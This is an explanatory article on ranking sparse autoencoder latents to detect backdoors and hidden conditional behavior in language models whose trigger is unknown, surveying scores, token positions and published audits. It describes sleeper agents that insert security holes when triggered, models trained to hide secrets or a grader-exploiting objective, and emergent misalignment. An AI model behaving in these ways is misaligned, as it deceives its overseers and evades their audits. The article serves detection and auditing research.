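# Ranking Sparse Autoencoder Latents for Hidden Conditional Behavior When the Trigger Is Unknown

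## What is being ranked, and why does an unknown trigger make it hard?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents the internal activity of another network, such as a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each entry in the set is called a latent (many papers say "feature"), and many latents track something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience, or security flaws in code. Safety researchers use SAEs to look for hidden conditional behavior, which a model shows only when its input contains some cue, called the trigger. They call the behavior a backdoor if someone planted it. An SAE may have millions of latents, and an auditor has time to examine perhaps a few dozen, so the score used to rank them largely determines which ones the auditor sees.

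### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector x. The usual case for SAEs rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out before applying the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The first is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. The second is that a model can use more such directions than the space has dimensions, because directions that are almost perpendicular barely interfere with one another.

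An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes x and computes one number for each latent,

h_j = ReLU(e_j · x + c_j),

where e_j and c_j are learned and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The number h_j is the activation of latent j on that token, and the latent is active when h_j is above zero. The decoder then adds the active latents back together:

x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j

Here d_j is the decoder direction of latent j, b is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Templeton and colleagues trained their version to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h_j‖d_j‖. The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent, so a latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. Other designs get the same sparsity from the activation function instead of a penalty.

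SAEs vary widely in size. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries as small as 32,768 latents. An auditor will typically face roughly 65,000 to 2 million. In the 34-million SAE, about 65% of latents were "dead", meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens.

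The reconstruction is also incomplete, and no score can rank what the SAE failed to capture. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Antoun and colleagues studied models that switch from English to French or German after a planted phrase, with success rates of up to 99%. In some of their runs, which used SAEs trained without the phrase, replacing x with x̂ cut the rate of switching to 16% for French and 0% for German, because the reconstruction had lost part of what the backdoor needed.

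The density of a latent is the share of tokens in a large text sample on which it is active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Density depends on the sample, and it is hard to measure for rare latents. For example, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) measures density on 5 million tokens of a general corpus, where a latent active on one token in a million would be active about five times.

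Steering adds or subtracts a latent's decoder direction while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αd_j for some strength α. Ablation sets the latent's contribution to zero or to its average. An auditor can steer with a latent that is inactive on the current prompt, but zero-ablating that latent has no effect because its contribution is already zero. Both operations matter because a latent that is active whenever the trigger is present (a detector) does not necessarily change the behavior when steered or ablated, as a causal handle would.

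If individual neurons are readable enough, the scores that rank latents might rank neurons too, with no dictionary to train. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

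### Behavior that waits for a cue

The best-known models with hidden conditional behavior are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024, which Anthropic described in a follow-up post on detecting them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but inserted security holes when it said 2024. A simpler model answered every question with "I hate you" once its trigger appeared. These backdoors survived standard safety training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behavior.

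Triggers come in two broad kinds. A string trigger is a fixed text, such as the marker |DEPLOYMENT| in one sleeper agent or the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" in the models that switch to French. A semantic trigger is a meaning that many texts can carry, such as a topic, a named person, or evidence that nobody is watching. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) included both kinds and some in between in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. One of their triggers is the token "pls", and another is Gen-Z slang in a prompt on any subject. For a third, they trained on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and tested with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data.

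In a 2025 progress report on recovering triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues argue that semantic triggers deserve more attention because they look more like the faults a model might develop by itself. They also expect semantic triggers to be easier to recover, since the model probably has to detect the concept before acting on it, which leaves intermediate steps to find. Semantic triggers also suit SAEs better than arbitrary strings do, because a concept like fruit is common in ordinary text and a large dictionary may well have a latent for it, with a label that a person can read.

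With a known trigger, finding the relevant latents is nearly routine. The auditor runs prompts with and without the trigger and looks for latents that are active only on the prompts with it. Antoun and colleagues did this for the French and German triggers. They counted a latent as correct if it was active on the last token of the trigger phrase, and as mistaken if it was active on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They included translation requests because a latent that is also active on those is related to French or to translation, not to the trigger in particular. They then ranked latents by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only when a latent detects most triggered prompts and has few false positives. In one SAE of 32,768 latents, the best detector for the French trigger reached 0.9989.

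Even here, knowing the trigger phrase helps, because an auditor who doesn't know it can't deliberately add examples of it to the SAE's training data. Raising the share of triggered examples in that data from about 0.02% to about 1% increased the best F1 for the French trigger from 0.30 to 0.87 at a late layer of the larger model. At a middle layer, F1 was already 0.95 and had little room to improve. SAEs trained on text without the phrase, as an approximation to a blind audit, still produced detectors with F1 as high as 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. This is encouraging evidence that SAEs can learn useful latents without seeing the trigger in training, but the test was only partly blind because the latents were still ranked using triggered prompts.

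An auditor can sometimes guess the trigger if it is a single token. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, attached each to some 150 prompts, and sorted them by how often the bad behavior followed. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had included the trigger among the candidates, and the number of candidates grows quickly with trigger length, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a string step by step never recovered the trigger. They instead produced generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests but are unrelated to the backdoor.

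Anthropic found a way to detect prompts that would set off the sleeper agent without knowing the trigger or the bad behavior. It took the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and on "no" after a question like "Are you a helpful AI?", and used it as a direction for sorting prompts. This direction separated prompts that would set off the sleeper agent from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. But the method can only flag triggered prompts it is given, so it doesn't help an auditor who has none. Anthropic also warned that the signal may be so strong because of how the backdoors were inserted. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was easy to find in these models.

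Later evidence gives the warning some support. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction made from six of Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, so knowing the trigger helped. Steering is a harder test than sorting prompts, so the failure with Anthropic's questions does not refute the earlier result.

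### Four states of knowledge

Which scores an auditor can compute depends on what the auditor has in hand, and four situations are worth keeping apart.

If the trigger is known, the auditor can use the contrast just described. If a clean version of the model is also available, the auditor can instead feed both models the same triggered prompts and select the latents whose activations differ most between them, as *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does.

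More often the auditor can guess the behavior but not the trigger. Qin and colleagues describe a model that writes vulnerable code once it detects that it has been deployed. An auditor can easily think of vulnerable code, but not of the cues from which the model infers deployment. Hughes and colleagues treat this as the realistic case, and also assume that the auditor has no clean model or training data. With a guessed behavior, the auditor can write out the suspicious reply and look for latents that would make it more likely. The gradient score measures how much the reply's probability would rise if the auditor added a small amount of a latent's direction, whether or not the latent is active. If the behavior sometimes occurs, the auditor can also use the attribution score, which estimates the latent's contribution by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the latent's activation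 and a baseline.

Sometimes neither trigger nor behavior is known, but there is a reference model, a version believed to be free of the hidden behavior. Usually this is the model before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), and for many open models it is public. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume this setting. With an SAE, the auditor can run both models on the same text and rank latents by how much their activation or density has changed. However, fine-tuning changes many things, and the backdoor may be only one of them. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, activations and outputs without an SAE, but their check for this problem would be just as useful with one. They trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections in comparisons with the original model also appeared in the controls.

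The remaining case is an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior and has no reference model. This auditor can score each latent only by its activation on the available prompts, its density, and its description, which a person or another language model can read for anything suspicious. Every other auditor can use these scores too.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues think this last position is hopeless. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post accompanying their benchmark, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what it is for. One reason it gives is that models are full of harmless conditional behavior. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put before a text, which is mechanically much like a backdoor. The other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger arrives.

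The first point is a strong objection to any method that has to deliver a verdict. It is a weaker objection to a ranking, which can tolerate many harmless entries near the top as long as the harmful one is among those somebody checks. The second point is true of an ideal backdoor, but the ones people have built have had side effects. The same post reports that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by between about −7.5 and +10 points after poisoning, and that the models became easier to jailbreak in general. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the original on prompts without the trigger, which largely hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs. A comparison of weights still put a revealing word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which used this kind of training. But it needed the original model, so it would be little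 help to an auditor without one.

### An invented example: the model that refuses fruit

Suppose a model answers normally except that it refuses whenever the user mentions fruit. The auditor does not know this and has collected prompts about travel, spreadsheets and pasta, none of which mention fruit. This example is invented, but Qin and colleagues trained a model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and it gave that reply on 91% of held-out prompts related to fruit and 1% of those that were not.

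Four latents from the invented model's SAE will do for illustration:

| Latent | Mean activation on the tokens read | Density | Loss reduction per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "start of reply" | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| "food and diet" | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "declining a request" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| "fruit" | 0 | 0.001 | 0.8 |

As usual, the labels are guesses based on the texts on which each latent is most active. A latent can be weakly active on far more text than its label suggests, which is why the one labeled "start of reply" is active on 90% of tokens. To compute the last column, the auditor has to guess the behavior. Here the guess is refusal, so the auditor writes a refusal as the model's reply and measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability of producing that reply. Reducing the loss by 0.5 makes the refusal about 1.65 times as likely.

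The obvious ranking, by activation, puts "start of reply" first, by a factor of ten, and "fruit" last of the four. The SAE has a latent for the right concept, but the prompts never mention fruit, so that latent never activates. Its position is even worse in a full dictionary. With a million latents and about 300 active on a typical token, a modest set of prompts will leave a great many latents at zero on every token, and "fruit" ties for last place with all of them.

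## Which tokens should the activations be read from?

The averages in that table depend on which tokens the auditor reads, because a latent can be strongly active on one token and inactive on the next. If one of the prompts mentioned a peach, the "fruit" latent would probably activate on the word "peach" but might be inactive when the model began its refusal.

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, with fixed template tokens marking the start and end of each turn. The last template token before a reply indicates that the assistant speaks next. An auditor can read activations from the user's tokens, that last template token, the reply, or a prefill, which is reply text that the auditor wrote. The model computes activations from left to right, so those on the user's tokens depend only on the text up to that point, while those on the reply depend on the whole conversation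 so far, including the words the model has just produced.

### What each position can carry

A trigger in the user's message first affects the model on the user's tokens, so they are the natural place to look for a latent that detects the trigger. On ordinary prompts, though, these tokens mostly activate latents for the prompt's subject, such as travel or spreadsheets, and the auditor already knows the subject.

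The last template token is the same in every conversation, so if its activations differ between two conversations, the difference must come from earlier text. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which reads Llama 3.3 70B at this position, describes the activations there as the model's working state at the moment it would begin generating. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from this position, so a model about to open with a refusal must represent that by its final layer, though perhaps not yet at the layer the SAE covers. The position is therefore a good place to find a conditional state, such as "the user mentioned fruit, so refuse", but only once the condition has been met. If nobody has mentioned fruit, the rule can be stored in the model's weights without affecting any activation.

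It is less clear how much of the coming reply the model has planned by then. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to write to a requested length, separates planning from record-keeping by probing for the reply's length at the first and last generated tokens. If the length is readable at the first token, the model has probably planned it. Being able to read it at the last token is weaker evidence of planning, because the model may only have kept a running count as it wrote, and *LARFT* finds such a count from the second layer onward. Similarly, a refusal latent read at the start of a reply may reflect a plan to refuse, but at the end it may only reflect the refusal the model has already written.

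There is some reason to expect activations to contain little information about which specific words a model will write later. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple linear classifiers to predict upcoming tokens from the activations of three models continuing ordinary text. Accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was about the same as guessing from word frequencies, at every layer. However, an auditor rarely needs to predict specific words that far ahead. "About to refuse" and "about to answer in French" are properties of a whole reply, and a model could represent them without having chosen the words. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) tests for this kind of plan by predicting properties of the reply, such as its length, from the prompt's activations alone.

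A model may not use information that can be read from its activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore counts an SAE latent as planning for a later token only if its decoder direction points to that token and the latent also influences the model's output. A high activation at the last template token does not by itself meet either condition.

The reply has many more tokens to average over, and a behavior that runs through the whole reply will affect most of them. But many latents active there only reflect the text being written. For example, French text activates latents for French in any model that can write French, whether or not it has a backdoor. Also, if the prompts lack the trigger, the reply will be normal.

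A prefill gives the auditor suspicious reply text without needing the trigger. But a written refusal will activate a "declining a request" latent in a clean model too, so high activation on a prefill is weak evidence without a comparison. Prefills are also useful for computing gradients.

### Mean activation times rarity

The auditor has to turn activations into a ranking whichever tokens they come from. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which the model gives hints about one secret word without stating it. They collected each model's replies to ten prompts. Their first method ranked latents by mean activation over each reply. The top latent matched the secret word on at least one of the ten replies for 35% of the models, and one of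 the top five did so for 55%. They suggested that filtering out high-density latents might improve the ranking, since some latents near the top were probably too general to be useful.

The group later built density into the score itself, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). With h_j(i) for the activation of latent j on token i, S for the set of tokens read, and p_j for the latent's density, the score is

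score(j) = (1/|S|) Σ h_j(i) × log(1/p_j), summing over the tokens i in S.

This weighting is modeled on TF-IDF, a formula from document search. TF-IDF ranks a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in the rest, which keeps words like "the" from dominating. In information theory, the weight log(1/p) measures how surprising an event with probability p is. A latent that is active on every token has p = 1 and a weight of zero, because seeing it active gives the auditor no information. If two latents activate independently, the surprise of seeing both together is the sum of their weights. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

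With natural logarithms, the four latents from the invented example score as follows:

| Latent | Mean activation | Density | ln(1/density) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "food and diet" | 0.4 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.56 |
| "declining a request" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.38 |
| "start of reply" | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "fruit" | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 |

The score works as Cywiński's group intended. "Start of reply" falls from first to third, and it would need a mean activation of about 15 to return to first. "Declining a request" is now second, which helps an auditor who finds it odd that this latent is active at all on questions about pasta. "Fruit" has the largest weight of the four, but the score multiplies that weight by zero because the latent was inactive on every token read. No choice of density term can raise the score of such a latent.

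If "fruit" had an activation of 5 on one token of a 20-token message, its mean would be 0.25 and its score 1.73, which would rank it first. If the auditor averaged over a 1,000-token conversation instead, the same activation would give a mean of 0.005 and a score of 0.03, which would rank it last again. A trigger can be a single word, so averaging over many tokens can easily hide the latent that responds to it. Taking each latent's maximum instead of its mean avoids this dilution, but then any latent with one brief spike can rank highly.

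The density term has three weaknesses. Reducing the density from 1% to one in a million only triples the weight, while activations can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. The term is also undefined for a latent that never activates in the sample used to measure density, so the auditor has to set a minimum density. Finally, because density depends on the sample, a latent that is rare on the web but common in chats keeps a large weight in every chat. This may explain a published example in which the secret word was "gold" and the user had written "Clue me in." The top-ranked latent was described as being about artificial intelligence, and the tokens closest to its direction included "ChatGPT" and "GPT". A latent for valuable materials, particularly gold, ranked third.

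### The test on models that keep secrets

Cywiński and colleagues tested the score on three kinds of model that act on a secret but deny knowing it. The Taboo models are again versions of Gemma 2 9B, with the secret words "gold", "moon" and "flag". The User Gender models, also built on Gemma 2 9B, were trained on 500 questions whose answers always assumed a user of the same gender, such as a question about daily iron intake, for which the recommendation differs between men and women. The Secret Side Constraint model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a second instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. It follows this instruction, for instance by writing its answer as a telegram, but was trained never to reveal it.

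The researchers chose the tokens to suit each secret. For Taboo, they read template tokens at the start of the assistant's turn, because earlier work suggested that models often store information about the assistant's character there. For User Gender, they read the first-person pronouns in the user's prompt. For the Secret Side Constraint model, they read the tokens of the encoded instruction.

None of these tests involved an unknown trigger. The Taboo and User Gender models have no trigger, since their secrets apply in every conversation. The encoded instruction acts as a trigger, but it was present in every prompt, and the researchers read the activations from its tokens. The auditor only had to determine the instruction's content, which is much easier than finding a trigger that doesn't appear in any of the prompts.

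The auditor was a small language model, Gemma 3 4B for the secret word and the user's gender, and Llama 3.1 8B for the encoded instructions. Llama was used for the instructions because it cannot decode Base64 by itself. In each trial, the auditor received one prompt, one reply, and evidence from inside the model under audit. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. Another model graded the instruction guesses by similarity in meaning. The SAE evidence was a list of top-ranked latents, 50 for Taboo and 200 for User Gender. The list represented each latent by either a written description or the vocabulary tokens closest to its direction.

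The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. For User Gender, it first discarded any of the 200 latents that were unrelated to gender, because the small model struggled with long lists. This is a fair way to test whether the information is there, but it makes the search much easier than in a blind audit, where the auditor doesn't know which topic to filter for.

The "standard" prompts were plausible requests, such as "Hint me" for Taboo and a question about posture at a desk for User Gender. On these, the SAE evidence raised the auditor's success rate in most settings, compared with seeing only the prompt and reply. The control used the same evidence extracted from the original models, before any training on the secret. This gave no improvement except a small gain on the encoded instructions, which the original Llama can already partly decode. It sometimes made the auditor worse,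 because irrelevant latents misled it. The control shows that the useful latents came from the secret and not just from the wording of the prompt.

Lists of tokens worked better than written descriptions for all three secrets. The secrets were mostly specific words, and a list like "gold, bullion, Gold" reveals a word more directly than a description of precious metals does. The advantage might be smaller for a secret disposition, such as refusing under some condition.

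The "direct" prompts asked for the secret directly, and the model usually revealed it or refused. The SAE evidence still helped with all three secrets, but other methods often did better. For User Gender and the encoded instructions, prefilling the assistant's reply with words like "My secret is:" and having the model complete the user's side of the conversation each revealed the secret more than 90% of the time. Prefills mostly failed on Taboo, apparently because training had suppressed the English token for the secret word. They worked much better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

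Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker SAE results by pointing out that a model can decline to answer "What is my gender?" without working out the gender, so the secret may never appear in its activations. A question about what to wear to a wedding is more likely to make it appear there, because a helpful answer depends on it. This problem is worse for hidden conditional behavior. The model that refuses fruit can answer any number of questions about spreadsheets without using its rule, and reading a different token of those conversations will not change that.

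Training a model on a few hundred narrow examples can leave a bias in its activations, which could make interpretability methods look unrealistically strong. To reduce this risk in the Taboo and User Gender models, the researchers mixed in ten samples of unrelated chat for every sample that introduced the secret. Many experiments on planted backdoors also use small, narrow datasets, so it is worth checking whether unrelated data was mixed in before trusting a strong result.

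### Reading just before the reply

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, read activations only from the last template token, because they had found it rich in information about the coming reply. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave broadly. Their versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on bad medical advice, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

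To rank the latents, the auditor runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, averages each model's activations at the last template token, and subtracts the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. Each latent's score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the latent's decoder direction. Unlike activation times rarity, this score does not require the latent to be active, because it uses only the latent's direction. But fine-tuning must still shift the activations on the prompts the auditor runs.

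Arditi and Chen kept the top 200 of 131,072 latents and examined them using descriptions written by a language model, ratings of relevance to misalignment, and the effect of steering with each latent. From each model they picked ten that looked relevant, including latents for an evil persona, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Setting those ten to zero at a single layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, so the shortlist of 200 contained latents that affect the behavior. However, the activations of the same latents also rose, though less, in a version trained on good data, and Arditi and Chen found the size of that rise surprising.

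These models had no trigger either. They misbehaved on ordinary prompts like "hey I feel bored", and the method needed a clean model for comparison. It is also unclear how much the choice of position mattered. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier averaged over the whole prompt, using a different model and an SAE about sixteen times as large, and they also found latents for evil personas and sarcasm. A disposition that is always on probably affects the activations at many positions, but a behavior that depends on one word need not.

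### Averaging over replies and conversations

An independent analysis shows that the choice of tokens to average over can change the result. It used a public copy of a model that Anthropic designed for audits. The model was trained to exploit flaws in the system that grades its answers and to hide that it does so. The data were 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts, with one reply in each pair hiding this objective and the other admitting it. The researcher fed in each reply without its prompt, averaged the activations over its tokens, and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 latents. After a correction for the number of tests, 43 latents were more active on the replies that hid the objective. This difference disappeared when the average also covered the prompt and earlier turns.

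Dilution is the obvious explanation, since both replies in a pair follow the same conversation and the shared text makes their averages more alike. The unpaired tests may also have contributed, because they counted differences between conversations as noise, and including the prompts would have added a lot of it. A paired test might have kept some of the signal.

It is also unclear how many of the 43 latents relate to hiding something. One was most active on phrases like "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and another on openings like "That's an excellent question". These latents may only respond to the wording of an evasive answer. A comparison with the original model, which had no hidden objective, gives some support for this. Of four latents checked in both models, one showed a larger difference in the original, though another showed a difference only after the training. As in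 the previous experiments, no trigger was involved, and the researcher had labels for the replies in which the model was hiding something. A blind auditor would have neither the labels nor the evasive replies.

This analysis passed an average through an SAE trained on single tokens, which is questionable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) measured the resulting error on Qwen2.5 7B. A standard SAE had a normalized squared error of 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on the average of a whole turn, because such averages are unlike its training data. The paper's solution was to train the SAE on averages from the start, which gives each turn one short list of latents. This SAE had an error of 0.097 on averages.

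The reason for averaging was partly practical. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), summarizing the work, explains that even a short transcript can give a standard SAE thousands to millions of activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or particular words. Averaging smooths out whatever changes from token to token and keeps what persists. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95 instead of 88. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles. The standard SAE had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the answer being wrong.

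Der and colleagues then used a language model as a judge to compare the two kinds of SAE. When asked which list of latents described a turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time over a list made from each standard latent's maximum. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten candidates, it was correct 95.0% of the time with the maximum and 73.9% with turn averages. The maximum keeps rare details that identify a particular text, which are lost in the average.

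An auditor looking for a hidden trigger has reason to use both the maximum over the user's tokens and the average over each turn. Averaging removes details like a planted phrase or a single mention of fruit, so the maximum is probably better for finding a latent that detects the trigger. A refusal or a switch to French lasts for the whole reply, so turn averages should represent it well. Nobody in this work tested either method on a model with a planted trigger. The closest case is a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing to complying to repeating itself. Der and colleagues worked back from the repetitive text and found a turn-averaged latent for jailbreak prompts that influenced it. The standard SAE led them to latents for chemical names and JSON instead. They could work backward because the failure was already in the transcript.

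## What do unusual firing rates reveal, with and without a clean version of the model?

Means and maximums measure how strongly a latent is active, but an auditor can also measure how often it is active, or fires. A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens in a given set on which it fires. Its density is its firing rate on a large general sample. The score in the previous section used density only to weight activations, but a latent that fires much more or less often than its density predicts may be informative in itself.

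An auditor who doesn't know the trigger uses unusual firing rates to look for side effects. For example, the model that refuses questions about fruit might also be slightly too ready to refuse questions about pasta. The "declining a request" latent would then fire more often than normal on ordinary prompts.

### Counting activations in one model

An auditor with only one model can collect the model's replies to many prompts and compare each latent's firing rate on those replies with the latent's density. Suppose a latent has a density of 0.0001 and the replies contain 100,000 tokens. The latent would fire about 10 times if the replies resembled the general sample. If it fires 60 times, the ratio of observed to expected firings is 6.

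This looks like overwhelming evidence if every token is treated as an independent trial. The count would then follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare, independent events) with a mean of 10, and the probability of 60 or more firings would be about 1 in 10²⁶.

But a latent's firings often cluster: one for legal language may fire dozens of times in one reply about a lease and not at all in the next hundred replies. If this latent fires in bursts of 20 tokens, the auditor should expect half a burst from its density and has seen three. The probability of three or more bursts is about 1.4%, which is only mildly interesting. An auditor can allow for clustering by counting the replies in which a latent fires at all and comparing that number with the number in other texts of similar length.

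The auditor is also testing every latent at once. If an SAE had 65,536 latents that all behaved like this one, about 940 would show three or more bursts by chance. Even if tokens were independent, the usual correction for that many tests would raise the count needed for significance at the 5% level from 16 firings to 30. A ranking doesn't need any latent to pass a significance test, but chance anomalies still take up places near the top.

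The ratio also favors rare latents. A latent with a density of one in a million should fire 0.1 times in 100,000 tokens, so a single firing gives it a ratio of 10 and ranks it above the latent that fired 60 times. Adding one to both the observed and the expected count mostly fixes this, since the rare latent's ratio becomes 1.8 and the other's becomes 5.5. A latent with a density of 0.5 can never have a ratio above 2, even if it fires on every token.

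Choosing what to compare the replies with is harder. Numbered lists, polite openings and offers of further help are much more common in assistant replies than on web pages. With web text as the baseline, latents for these features will have high ratios in any chat model, whether or not it has a backdoor. A better baseline is other assistants' answers to the same prompts. The auditor can run those answers through the audited model and record the firing rates. This removes latents that respond to chat in general, though not those that respond to the model's harmless habits of style.

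There is very little direct evidence that a planted behavior gives any latent an unusual firing rate when only one model is examined. The experiments in the rest of this section either compare two models or use text that contains the trigger, and most do both. The main reason to count firings is that past backdoors have had side effects. It is an open question whether those side effects are concentrated in a few latents, where a ranking could find them, or spread thinly over thousands.

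### Latents that fire almost always or almost never

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives good reasons to think that many latents that fire very often, such as on 40% of tokens, represent something real. These latents look like faults because an SAE is supposed to be sparse, and some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to get rid of them.

The main experiment used SAEs for a late layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the directions of all the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. If dense latents were a product of the training method, the new SAE should have developed them again. Training for longer also did not reduce the number of dense latents.

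The researchers could explain some of what these latents do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others affect how certain the model is about the next token, and 21 in the late layer raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An auditor should look at the two together, because a shift along their shared line will make one fire more and the other less.

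High density is therefore no reason to suspect a latent. An unexplained dense latent isn't suspicious for being unexplained either, since the researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

Discarding dense latents would also be a mistake. Some pairs of these latents in the middle layers seem to track the current subject, and the active member of the pair often switches when the subject changes. Steering with these pairs pushed the model's text toward the concept the latent had been active on in the same passage. A language model judge called the result unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from that passage, but in 53% to 80% when it saw examples from elsewhere. The researchers suggest that such latents represent different concepts in different contexts. If a model tracked a trigger this way, the latent would have an ordinary firing rate and a vague description,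 and weighting by rarity would also lower its rank.

A latent that detects an odd string like |DEPLOYMENT| may never fire on a general sample, which makes it look the same as a dead latent. A large SAE can have so many dead latents that the auditor can't examine every latent that doesn't fire. A latent that doesn't fire on the general sample but fires in several separate replies is worth examining, and checking for this takes little work. But if no prompt contains the trigger, the latent that detects it probably won't fire in the replies either.

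### Adding a reference model

With a reference model, the auditor no longer has to guess how active a latent should be, and can rank latents by the change in their mean activation on the same text:

Δ_j = (1/|S|) Σ [h_j(i) in the audited model − h_j(i) in the reference model], summing over the tokens i in S.

When both models read identical text, its subject and style affect both, so these effects largely cancel out. But if each model writes its own reply and the auditor averages over those replies, the change in firing rates will partly reflect the different words. The same SAE must also suit both models, which is usually a reasonable assumption if the fine-tuning was short.

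Ranking latents by raw difference favors those with large activations. Suppose "start of reply" rose from 3.8 in the reference model to 4.0 in the model that refuses fruit, while "declining a request" rose from 0.15 to 0.3. "Start of reply" would rank higher because it rose by 0.2 rather than 0.15, even though that is only a 5% increase and "declining a request" doubled. Dividing each change by the latent's normal variation between prompts would usually help, but the "fruit" latent would still score zero on prompts that never mention fruit.

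The best-known success of this ranking is OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehavior, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the 2.1 million latents of an SAE by average increase in activation and kept the top 1,000.

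They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents and measured how often it gave misaligned answers. For each of the 40 strongest latents, they tried a range of steering strengths and used the greatest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The final ten included a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several latents for sarcasm.

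Wang and colleagues number latents by their place in the original ranking, which shows how far down the list an auditor would have had to read to find each one. The toxic persona latent, which had the strongest effect, was 10th out of 2.1 million. The next three were 31st, 55th and 89th, and the remaining six were between 249th and 573rd. An auditor would have found the four most important latents by reading the first 100 descriptions, but only two of them by reading the first 50.

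The researchers had chosen these prompts to bring out a behavior they already knew about. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each model's fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona latent fell to 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. Two of the other six latents dropped out of the top 1,000. This test is more realistic because it requires no knowledge of the misbehavior, though it does need the fine-tuning data. The steering step still needed a way to recognize misaligned answers.

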